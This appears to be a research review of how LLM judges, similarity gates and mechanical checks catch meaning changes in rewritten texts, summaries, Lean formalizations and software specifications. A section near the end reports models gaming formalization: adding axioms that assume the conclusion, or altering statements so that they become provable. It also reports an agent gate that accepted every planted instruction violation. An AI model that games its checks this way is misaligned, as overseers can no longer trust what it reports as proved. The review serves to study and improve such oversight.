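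With the original context, two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemma 4, scored changes in the first half of a document up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, than changes in the second half. For the other judges, the difference was about one point at most. Unrelated surrounding text raised scores in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and change, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues think this is because a changed sentence can contradict related sentences around it but not unrelated ones. If so, an altered instruction may be easier to miss in a request that mixes unrelated tasks, although the researchers did not test requests.

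They also varied the prompt, using Gemma 4. Removing the descriptions of the four scoring bands raised the mean score for negated documents from 81 to 91. A stricter rubric, which reserved its top band for texts that are "completely equivalent", lowered the mean to 64. Even with this rubric, Gemma put 75% of the and/or swaps in the top band. Some of those swaps may be harmless, but in a contract, swapping "and" and "or" can change what each party owes.

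A more formal method did worse. Gemma listed the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, and a program computed the overlap between the lists. Documents compared with exact copies of themselves averaged only 58, because the model listed different triples each time, and altered pairs outscored identical pairs of the same length about 40% of the time. Ordinary scores also varied when a judge scored the same single-sentence pair twice, by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average depending on the judge, so a borderline output could pass on one call and fail on the next.

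### Reversals, roles and numbers in similarity models

The reversed grant-funding sentence in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* scored high, as reversed sentences had in earlier work. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) cites 2019 work by Blagec and colleagues in which negated and opposite sentences scored higher than sentences that really were similar, on every model tested.

Frias argues that such comparisons partly measure wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, an instruction and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while an instruction and its full restatement shared about 6%. Frias therefore built a set of 80 pairs that included both reversals and restatements in wording close to the original and in wording far from it.

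The tests measured the probability that a faithful pair scores higher than an unfaithful one, with 0.5 expected from random scoring. When the unfaithful pairs were closely worded reversals and the faithful pairs were distantly worded restatements, this probability was zero in 13 of 18 comparisons. With wording balanced, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine embedding configurations. The two best configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 on complete reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap. Embeddings from at least the stronger models can therefore carry the information that a gate needs.

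Frias audited a production agent system's gate, which accepted a rewritten instruction whenever its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. The gate accepted all 56 planted violations, and none scored below 0.83. For patients with chest tightness, one violation replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The gate also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so its verdicts didn't distinguish them from violations. The similarity scores were least able to separate violations from faithful rewrites when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and they were close to chance on negations and deleted conditions.

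Two simple repairs failed on a second, separately written set of texts. A rule that took word overlap into account reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the first set but only 0.53 on the second. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected, so 0.5 is chance.) An entailment model used in place of the embedding model also dropped to about chance on the second set. These small samples by a single author are little evidence of how common such gates are, but they do show that a threshold of 0.60 was plainly useless for texts that differ by one word.

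*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 14 multilingual embedding models and more than 275 languages. A program turns an English sentence into a graph of its meaning, makes one edit to the graph and generates a new sentence from it. A model passes if it places a translation of the original closer to the original than to the edited sentence. Explicit negation was the easiest edit to detect on all three datasets. Models did worse when the edit swapped agent and patient, replaced a word with its antonym, or replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs in which one sentence had changed than on single sentences.

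The test may be easier than it looks. To remove failed edits, Michail and colleagues discarded any edited sentence that an entailment model classified as equivalent to the original. Nearly all the remaining pairs were valid in a manual check, but the filter will also have removed real changes of meaning that the entailment model could not detect.

Numbers are harder still. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, here 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the question closer to the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on small decimals such as 0.5 (62%) and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. The task requires models to compare figures as well as represent them,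 so they might do somewhat better at detecting that 20% had become 5%.

Regression metrics for translation handle negation fairly well. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) planted errors in the human reference and checked whether a metric then scored the output higher than it did with the clean reference. Two leading metrics, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, did so in 7% and 4% of cases when a negation was added or removed, and in 27% and 23% when names were changed. The figures for names may be unreliable, because a measure of character overlap rose by 43 points on average in the same test. Replacing a few names could hardly cause that, so the altered references probably differed from the clean ones in some other way too.

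### Summaries and grounded answers

Entailment models have long been used to check summaries, with uneven results. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 paper by Falke and colleagues, who found that models trained on standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries.

The weakness persists in the results of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), which used a small entailment model to match each claim in a text with evidence from its source. On answers that stayed close to their sources, the model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more freely, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

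The main current benchmark for such checks is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets in which people marked 29,320 claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Its errors mostly occurred naturally in model-written text, so it also serves as a check on planted-error tests. The best systems reach a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), whose company sells one of these systems, also report the two kinds of mistake separately in *GauntletScore*. Two commercial models that return probabilities instead of text accepted about 89% of the supported claims, but they also accepted, on average, about one third of the unsupported ones.

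That average conceals large differences between datasets. The published counts also allow a calculation of the accepted-error rate, shown here for one of the two models:

| Dataset | Unsupported before the check | False-acceptance rate | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 10% | 63% | 7% |
| Answers from retrieved passages (RAGTruth) | 8% | 21% | 2% |
| Chatbot claims (FactCheck-GPT) | 76% | 16% | 39% |

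The model missed most errors in news summaries, but its accepted-error rate was far higher on chatbot claims, most of which were unsupported. The figure for news summaries is based on only 57 unsupported items.

According to a review cited in *FaithLens* (2025), 9.1% of examples across LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark, HoVer, are ambiguous and 6.6% are mislabelled. It is hard to tell how much of the gap below 100% these flaws explain, because a few wrong labels can change the score a lot in a dataset with few unsupported claims.

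Requiring the judges to agree gave much better results. When both commercial models confidently found a claim supported, they were right on 5,837 of 5,911 claims, an error rate of 1.3% among accepted claims in a benchmark where 22% of all claims are unsupported. However, this rule settled only a fifth of the claims. On a sample, a general-purpose LLM judge was more balanced than either commercial model, keeping 79.7% of supported claims and catching 79.5% of unsupported ones.

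Checking a summary in smaller parts seems to help. Hobbs and Hinson's system splits a summary into parts, gives each part to several judges and combines their answers. It caught 33 of the 57 errors in news summaries, while the model in the table caught 21. AI agents analysed the items that only the combined system got right and attributed the gain in about half of them to reading the summary sentence by sentence, but nobody checked this analysis by hand. The finding is consistent with the result for long Wikipedia documents, where altering one sentence hardly changed an overall score.

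Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, reached a similar conclusion with planted errors. They used an LLM to produce answers at five levels of damage, from a correct paraphrase to an answer with most key facts altered. Scores from methods that compared the answer with a reference claim by claim matched the level of damage more closely than scores from LLM judges that rated the whole answer. The experiments date from 2025, so newer judges might do better.

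A judge also needs the right source. Kumar and colleagues tested three LLM judges on LLM-AggreFact. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive one without it, which cost at least ten times as much. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered their scores by 2 to 5 percentage points.

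LLM judges can do well on planted errors in reasoning. In *C2-Faith* (2026), they detected between 82.7% and 94.7% of altered reasoning chains. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate but also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. After a correction for false alarms, o4-mini performed best, but it identified the exact altered step only 68% of the time. A judge can therefore detect an error without locating it, which is enough to reject an output but gives a person little help in repairing it. Deletions were harder to judge, and the best correlation between the judges' coverage scores and the true coverage was about 0.33.

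### Meaning or surface cues

A judge could pass many of these tests by reacting to words rather than meaning. In the Wikipedia study, every negation added a "not", so a judge that treated any new "not" as a major change would have looked sensitive to meaning. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found similar behavior in two specialized metrics, MiniCheck and UniEval, whose scores often dropped when a rewrite added a negation but kept the meaning. One such rewrite changed "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought".

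Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier on surface features, such as word overlap, to see how well these worked alone, then grouped the summaries by how well it did on them. All six metrics they tested, including an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the summaries the classifier got wrong, which suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same features. But mislabelled summaries would also tend to fall in this group, and they would lower every metric's score there.

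Their other experiments are easier to interpret. They compared the effect of correcting faulty summaries with that of harmless rewording, and the entailment-based metric moved more for the rewording. They then appended an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to the summaries. This raised the scores of the entailment-based metric and three specialized ones by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as a real correction raised some of them. The phrase hardly affected the LLM judge, which consistently preferred the corrected summaries.

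When the source contradicted well-known facts, the LLM judge sometimes preferred a summary that was true in the world over one that matched the source. This happened in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the corresponding mistake with accurate sources. A similar bias could matter when a user asks for something unusual and the writer changes it to something more typical, but the experiment did not test requests.

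### Readers as the standard

Simplified texts allow a more direct test of preserved meaning, because people can read only the simplified version and then answer questions about the original. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) ran this test in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* with 112 native English speakers, 60 paragraphs and 180 questions. Readers of the original answered 78.3% correctly, and readers of a human simplification 77.2%. Readers answered 76.1% correctly with the best of nine automatic systems, 74.4% with ChatGPT and 20.5% with the worst system.

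Readers marked at least 14% of questions as unanswerable even with the best system's texts, compared with 12–14% with the human-written texts. Of the questions that readers could answer from both human versions, they marked about 8% as unanswerable from the best system's texts. Some of this will be due to chance, since only one person answered each question for most texts.

Similarity scores were poor substitutes for the readers. When BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, was used to compare each output with the original, its rank correlation with readers' accuracy across the nine systems was only 0.03, or −0.38 without the worst system. Nine systems are too few for a precise estimate, but a negative correlation is plausible because a system can raise its similarity score by rewriting less. A question-answering model that took the same test as the readers was a much better substitute,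 with a correlation of 0.84, or 0.74 without the worst system.

Similarity scores can mislead by penalizing harmless rewriting. In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (2024), they ranked GPT-4-Turbo lowest for keeping the meaning because it rewrote more. Human raters, however, judged that it had seriously changed or lost the meaning in 3.7% of cases, against 14.1% for Llama-3-8B.

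Simplification can also leave readers better informed. In a randomized Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), people who read a model's simplified text scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions than people who read the original. But reading tests check only the facts their questions cover, so a simplified contract could pass one even if it had lost an important condition.

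On ordinary rewrites, LLM judges can agree with a person as well as people agree with each other. Doan and colleagues' strict judge did so with one of the two labellers. In *German4All* (2025), which covers German paraphrases at several reading levels, an LLM judge's findings of added information correlated significantly with those of human annotators. The judge was stricter about lost information in the simplest versions, where some loss is part of the task.

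### Errors nobody planted

A planted-error test measures how often a judge accepts each kind of error that the tester chose. The false-acceptance rate in use also depends on the kinds of error that the writer makes:

$$1-q_0=\sum_k w_k a_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the share of errors of kind $k$ that the judge accepts, and $w_k$ is that kind's share of the writer's wrong outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of inserted negations and 40% of replaced names. A test with equal numbers of each gives a false-acceptance rate of 22.5%. If nine tenths of the writer's errors are replaced names, the real rate is 36.5%.

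A test may leave out some kinds of error. Kim and colleagues designed their seven types to match errors that annotators had marked in human translations, but the types covered a median of only 37.6% of those errors. Many of the rest were style errors, which are rarely serious, but others were mistranslations that fit no narrower category, and these are often serious. If a writer's errors had the same mix, a judge could catch every planted type and still accept up to 62% of the wrong outputs.

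Kim and colleagues also tested natural errors, using segments with two human translations. XCOMET-XXL's scores matched human ratings less closely where the reference contained an error, but so did those of a quality-estimation model that never used the reference, so these segments were probably just harder to score. The planted name changes had suggested a much clearer weakness.

The source of a planted error may matter too. Gharsallah and colleagues note that BUMP, a collection of 889 altered summaries, uses only human-written errors because model-generated errors differed systematically from human ones. In their own check, two evaluators compared errors planted by an LLM with errors planted by an expert and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. Both the LLM and the expert planted errors on purpose, however, and a model may make different errors when asked to summarize correctly.

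## Expert audits of formal mathematics and software specifications

Formal mathematics provides many naturally occurring errors to study. Models now translate large numbers of textbook theorems into Lean, a task called autoformalization, and experts have checked many of the translations by hand. The field also isolates the judge's task unusually well. Lean's kernel checks whether the proof is correct, which leaves the judge to decide whether the Lean statement preserves what the source meant, a property called *faithfulness*.

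A formal statement can be true and fully proved but have little to do with the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is 129. The Lean version stated only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. The kernel correctly accepts this, but the statement omits the problem's actual condition. Of 314 statements that the system proved, 73.6% were true and non-trivial, but the paper estimates that only about 43% captured their problems. That estimate is rough because it is based on one annotator's reading of 45 examples.

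### Translations that compile

The easiest test of a translation into Lean is whether it compiles, meaning that Lean can parse it and every expression has a valid type. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measures how many unfaithful translations pass this test, using eight systems' translations of 227 statements from four university textbooks. The paper's rule accepts a translation if it compiles and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both grade its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

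The most successful system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. Three reviewers who did not know the judges' grades read all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority found 54 of them wrong. So at least 27% of the agent's compiling translations differed in meaning from the source.

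One of these errors is in the formalization of a statement that a nonempty set of real matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same as the source but is false, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity. Gemini gave the Lean version 10 out of 10, as did one of the three human reviewers. GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

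Compiler error messages helped the agent but also caused most of its errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages as its only tool, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. Among versions of the agent with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements take more steps, which must explain some of the decline, but an agent that keeps editing until the error message disappears can also delete the condition that caused the error.

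Experts agreed with nearly all of the judges' acceptances. One expert read 70 of the agent's accepted translations and upheld 67. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 400 theorems by the same group, an expert upheld 135 of 138, but that expert could see the judges' scores. These error rates of 2% to 4% depend heavily on how well the translations were written. In a third audit, reviewers read translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and found that 6 of the 53 that compiled were wrong. About 4% of the translations the judges accepted were again wrong, but the judges had accepted 2 of the 6 wrong translations, a rate of one third, though six cases is a small sample. The reviewers split two to one over one of those two.

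With newer writers, the judge's main problem was the opposite one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements in one attempt, without tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% for each. It rejected 54 compiling translations in total. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections, they found only 4 real translation errors. In the notation used earlier, the share of rejections that are deserved is

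$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0}{(1-\theta)\,q_0+\theta\,(1-q_1)} .$$

If the judge errs on 10% of right translations and 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when the writer gets 30% of translations wrong, but only 8% are correct when the writer gets 1% wrong. The review has two weaknesses. Opus 5.5 checked some of its own work, and the two reviewers missed 10 of 57 errors in a trial on human-labelled translations. But Lean supports part of the conclusion, because it proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two translations in each pair differently. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so the error rate among them is unknown.

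### What back-translation missed

An audit of back-translation found a much worse result. Herald, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, had a published accuracy of 97% on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. Its developers measured this using back-translation and an LLM judge. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, reran the pipeline and also got 97%, but when they checked the translations by hand, they found that 67% were right.

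Those two numbers set a minimum for both error rates. If the judge passed 97% of translations and only 67% were right, at least 30 of every 97 it accepted were wrong, or 31%. Accepting every translation would have been barely worse, at 33%. The judge also accepted at least 30 of every 33 wrong translations, or 91%.

Errors of this kind also mislead people about how well whole systems perform. Published accuracies were 97% for translating miniF2F problems and 69% for proving them, which suggests that a system doing both should solve about two thirds. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* required the proved statement to match the original problem, and the best combination of translator and prover solved about 36%. The paper attributes a considerable part of the drop to the benchmark, in which the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems disagreed.

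Back-translation with newer models does better. Mei and Douglas used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the translator and GPT-5.5 as the judge, and this check alone caught 152 of 160 planted errors. Five of the eight errors it missed were among the twelve statements that had lost part of the source's content. GPT-5.5 caught all twelve when it compared the Lean statement with the source directly. Twelve cases is a small sample, but back-translation was weakest on lost content, which is what a user would worry about most after an incident like the OpenClaw one.

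### Adding mechanical checks to an LLM judge

Mei and Douglas's main experiment compared LLM judges with a combination of semantic, numerical and *vacuity* checks. (A vacuous statement is one that holds for empty reasons, such as contradictory assumptions.) The combination accepts a statement only if no check objects. They tested it on three labelled datasets:

- 471 statements about special functions, 182 right and 289 wrong, mostly from their own project to put the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* into Lean. The US standards agency NIST publishes this reference work.
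- 351 translations from *Beyond Compilation*, 245 right and 106 wrong.
- 367 undergraduate problems from the ProofNet benchmark, 163 right and 204 wrong.

They also tested LeanScorer, which has an LLM grade a statement piece by piece, and FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well formal and informal statements match. The first three numeric columns show accepted-error rates, and the last shows the share of correct special-function statements that each method rejected.

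| Method | Special functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet | Right statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% | 4.0% | 12.6% | 54.4% |
| FormalAlign | 42.1% | 35.3% | 80.0% | 75.8% |

Giving the LLM judges 16 statements at a time saved money but made them worse on every dataset. On special functions, GPT-5.5's accepted-error rate rose to 22.2% and Opus 4.6's to 35.2%.

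The combined checks achieved their low error rate by rejecting 45% of the correct statements. Some rejections were clearly arbitrary. The checks flagged 12 of 40 library statements, then 15 of the same 40 after a program had renamed the variables, which cannot change the meaning. Mei and Douglas accept this rejection rate because other agents and then a human expert review the flagged items. Without that review, it would be hard to accept.

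The special-functions result is also biased in favor of the combined checks, because 100 of the 289 wrong statements come from the project's log of corrected errors, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those. In the published breakdown, the combined checks missed 5 of the 184 planted errors, older mistakes and misprints, which are not from the log, and GPT-5.5 alone missed 8. GPT-5.5's other 20 misses are all among the remaining 105 statements, nearly all of which come from the log. The mechanical checks do find errors that a good LLM judge overlooks, but a fresh set of statements would probably show a smaller gap than 4.8% against 15.7%.

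GPT-5.2 labeled the items in the *Beyond Compilation* set as right or wrong, which may favor GPT-5.5, a judge from the same model family. ProofNet's labels come from a separate audit. On that dataset, the combination cut GPT-5.5's accepted-error rate by a little over a third.

### Testing a statement with numbers

The numerical check treats a formula as a claim about numbers. Take the reflection formula for the gamma function, which extends the factorial:

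$$\Gamma(s)\,\Gamma(1-s)=\frac{\pi}{\sin(\pi s)} .$$

A program reads the Lean statement and replaces each function with its counterpart in a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. It then computes both sides at points in the stated domain. At $s=0.3$ both are about 3.883. If the writer had used a cosine instead of the sine, the right side would be 5.345 and the statement would fail. For formulas about limiting behavior, the program tests whether the ratio of the two sides, or the size of the error, changes as claimed. A failure overrides any approval from the LLM judges.

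On the *Beyond Compilation* set, this check flagged 41 statements that GPT-5.2 had labelled correct, and expert review found a defect in every one. Most of the defects were in the source text, like the false Taylor bound described earlier. The check also found misprints in NIST's reference work, which the committee responsible for it confirmed. One formula had $\theta_4$ instead of $\theta_2$. At a test point, the sum in the formula equals 1.5982, which matches $\theta_2$, while $\theta_4$ gives 0.3972.

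Misprints are a problem for a judge that compares texts. GPT-5.5 flagged all seven corrected formulas in the test set because they differed from the printed page. The combined checks flagged both the corrected and the misprinted versions of all seven, so only a person could decide these cases.

The numerical check cannot handle most definitions, limits and infinite sums. It also depends on a table that pairs Lean's functions with Python's, and mistakes in adapting that table caused four false alarms on statements from outside research projects. Its most serious gap is that it can pass statements that are true but too narrow. If the writer restricted the reflection formula to real $s$ between 0 and 1, every sampled point would pass, although the theorem would cover much less than the source. A formula that fails only at isolated points will also pass unless the program samples one of them.

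Problems with a single answer allow another mechanical test. If Lean can prove a statement with two different answers filled in, the statement must have lost a condition. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to translations by open-weight models and flagged 5.4% of them. For statements by GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 1.8% of the problems. Two LLM judges had called 17 of the flagged open-weight translations faithful. When told that two different answers had been proved, both judges reversed all 17 verdicts. The question was leading, but the two proofs are evidence regardless of the judges' verdicts.

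In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) look for formal statements that are true but mistranslate the English by testing what they imply. A model lists claims that the English statement should imply and claims that it should not. It translates these into Lean, and a prover tries to derive each from the formal statement. A translation that dropped an assumption is too strong, so it implies things it shouldn't. The method caught 89.6% of planted errors and flagged 3.0% of faithful statements, while an LLM judge caught 63.3% of the errors. But the method relies on a learned model to choose and translate the claims, so a misreading of the source can carry over into the test.

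### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

The contradictory Fresnel statement described earlier got past the numerical check as well. The function is

$$C(z)=\int_0^z\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}t^2\right)dt ,$$

and the source describes its zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The Lean version assumes a sequence $z_0,z_1,z_2,\dots$ such that every term is a zero in that quadrant, every such zero appears somewhere in the sequence, and the real parts strictly increase.

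To see why no such sequence exists, start with the source's own approximation. The $n$-th zero $x_n+iy_n$ has

$$x_n\approx\lambda,\qquad y_n\approx\frac{\ln(\pi\lambda)}{\pi\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{4n-1},$$

so the zeros drift to the right and sink towards the real axis. The hundredth is near $20.0+0.066i$. The function also has a symmetry: substituting $it$ for $t$ in the integral gives $C(iz)=i\,C(z)$, and complex conjugation carries zeros to zeros. Together these imply that if $x+iy$ is a zero, so is $y+ix$. There is therefore a zero near $0.066+20.0i$, and later ones have real parts as close to 0 as one likes. Whichever zero the sequence starts with, another has a smaller real part, and an increasing sequence can never go back for it. The assumptions contradict each other.

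A judge could have rejected the statement without any of this mathematics, because the source orders the zeros by absolute value and the Lean version visibly orders them by real part. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, LeanScorer and FormalAlign all accepted it. Changing "real part" to "absolute value" would not have fixed the statement, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strict ordering of all the zeros by absolute value is also impossible. A sound version must specify that it covers only the zeros near the real axis, which the source leaves the reader to infer.

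The vacuity check, which found the problem after the statement had been proved, has two parts. The first tries Lean's simplest proof commands, and if one is enough, the statement may be a tautology. The second takes the finished proof, replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and recompiles it. An ordinary proof then fails to compile because its steps lead to a particular conclusion, but a proof that derives a contradiction from the assumptions still compiles.

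The second part needs a finished proof, which a new translation usually lacks. That is presumably why the vacuity check caught none of the 20 planted statements with impossible assumptions. As LLM judges, GPT-5.5 caught all 20 and Opus 4.6 caught 19. The contrast with the Fresnel case suggests that planted contradictions are easier to notice than accidental ones. The vacuity check can also miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use, and it raises false alarms because some legitimate theorems follow directly from definitions. Of 11 *Beyond Compilation* statements that it flagged despite a "right" label, 10 were fine.

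Mei and Douglas's project has proved many more equations than it has checked. Of the 8,833 numbered equations in NIST's library, the project had stated 1,326 in Lean and proved 1,142, but only 641 had passed the checks on meaning.

### Errors in the reference answers

People who write formal statements also make mistakes, and their statements often serve as the standard for judging models. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) audited 367 of ProofNet's reference formalizations and found 204 of them (56%) unfaithful. Of the unfaithful ones, 104 were mathematically false. Mei and Douglas broke down the 204 using the audit's labels: 75 claimed more than the source, 55 claimed less, 64 differed in some other way, and 10 had a source that was ambiguous or wrong. The same procedure found that 4.8% to 60.0% of the statements in six other benchmarks were unfaithful.

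A false reference statement limits the score a prover can reach, since no sound system can prove it. Other defects make problems easier, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* shows that scores can end up either too low or too high. Wrong references also affect translation tests that check whether a new statement is equivalent to the reference, because a correct translation will fail if the reference formalizes the problem incorrectly.

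Further review can change the labels again. *SemantEq* (2026) tested a tool for checking equivalence on 1,303 pairs of statements from a benchmark with human labels. Its developers re-examined the pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 labels to "not equivalent". They rechecked 88 of these because their own tool had not confirmed the match. A person made every final decision, but the choice of which labels to question favored the tool. The original annotators had also judged whether each statement matched the informal text, which is a slightly different question.

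Learned models can help find such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) formalizes the main results of 50 papers. The contributors reviewed each other's work, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol search for errors. The models exposed mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers, and in 7 more cases they found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team checked each finding by hand. No further errors had been found since the release, but the dataset is too new for this to be strong evidence that it is correct. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, has needed 511 corrections.

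A model that finds one error in a formal statement may still miss others. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), four experts matched each phrase of 460 informal statements, along with the surrounding context, to the corresponding Lean code, which took about eight person-months. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, judged whole statements with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, which is good enough for many accept-or-reject checks. Yet it identified every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. A developer who fixes the reported defects will often have to run the judge again, and an average model failed to find nearly two thirds of the defects in any of its three attempts.

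Feng, Mao and colleagues also removed the context from some statements, leaving the intended reading unclear. For example, one textbook says early on that its vector spaces are over the real or the complex numbers. Without that sentence, a theorem about "a vector space $V$" does not specify which numbers are meant. Astra reported too little information to decide in 28.2% of such cases. In the rest, it chose a reading and gave a firm verdict. With the context restored, it judged both possible readings correctly 96.9% of the time, so its weakness was in noticing the ambiguity. A judge faces much the same problem when a user types a short request.

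### Whether models exploit the gap

When one model both formalizes a problem and proves it, it can easily cheat by translating the problem into something provable. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The 303 test problems gave premises in English and asked whether a conclusion follows. The researchers counted an error as gaming if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have, whether or not the error was intentional.

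In one experiment, researchers told the models to prove the conclusion in one run and its opposite in another. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs. When the models could not prove the assigned statement, they usually reported failure, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. On the larger of the two problem sets, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of 203 problems, depending on the model and the prompt. After the researchers removed problems with faulty premises or labels, 0 to 4 remained. On the smaller set, both proofs succeeded for 3 to 11 of 100 problems, some of which were also flawed.

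The results changed when one call formalized the problem and a second call had to prove the fixed formalization. GPT-5 added new axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 such runs, and in more than half of those it assumed the conclusion. A program can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the fixed statement, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. In one problem, it treated a premise about an event's location as a premise about the event itself, after noting in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Comparing the stages did not reveal this error because both used the same wrong translation.

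In one case, DeepSeek-R1 changed "a design by Max", in the conclusion to be tested, into a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 noted the change in its reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.5, the LLM judge that Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut used, missed the error. They found no systematic gaming when a single call did the whole task, though they could only count errors that left some trace. Both models date from 2025, and neither had been trained on these tasks with proof success as the reward.

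### Specifications for software

Software verification has the same gap. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to check that the specification matches what people want. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, tested how well a model writes such specifications for robots that work alongside people. Gemini 3.1 Pro first extracted individual requirements from a description in ordinary English. It then discarded those that the verification tool could not express, and translated the rest into the tool's query language. For example, "the robot shall deliver the coffee within 200 seconds"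 might become

$$\mathbb P\,[\le 200]\,(\Diamond\ \text{delivered}),$$

a query for the probability that "delivered" becomes true within 200 time units. If the model wrote 2,000 instead of 200, the tool would run the query without complaint.

The researchers wrote 72 reference queries by hand for three scenarios. The tool accepted 95.8% of the model's queries as well formed, but only 77.8% had the right meaning, even with credit for equivalent and alternative formulations. This 18-point gap is comparable to the gaps in mathematics between the share of statements that compile and the share that are faithful, although three scenarios are a small sample. A user would have no reference queries, so the pipeline uses a second LLM to judge each query against the original description.

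Users would get worse results than the test suggests, for two reasons. The researchers gave each stage hand-written inputs, so mistakes in extraction could not affect the translation. The 81.8% figure for extraction also includes partial matches, in which the model's requirement was broader or narrower than the one people had written and so did not preserve their intent. In addition, the tool could not check 19 of the 71 requirements however they were translated, so a successful verification would cover at most 52 of them.

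### What experts had to decide about the Yang–Mills proof

In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the physics of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The committee, which included Michael Douglas of the special-functions study, kept the proof private while checking it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that "a computer settles" whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

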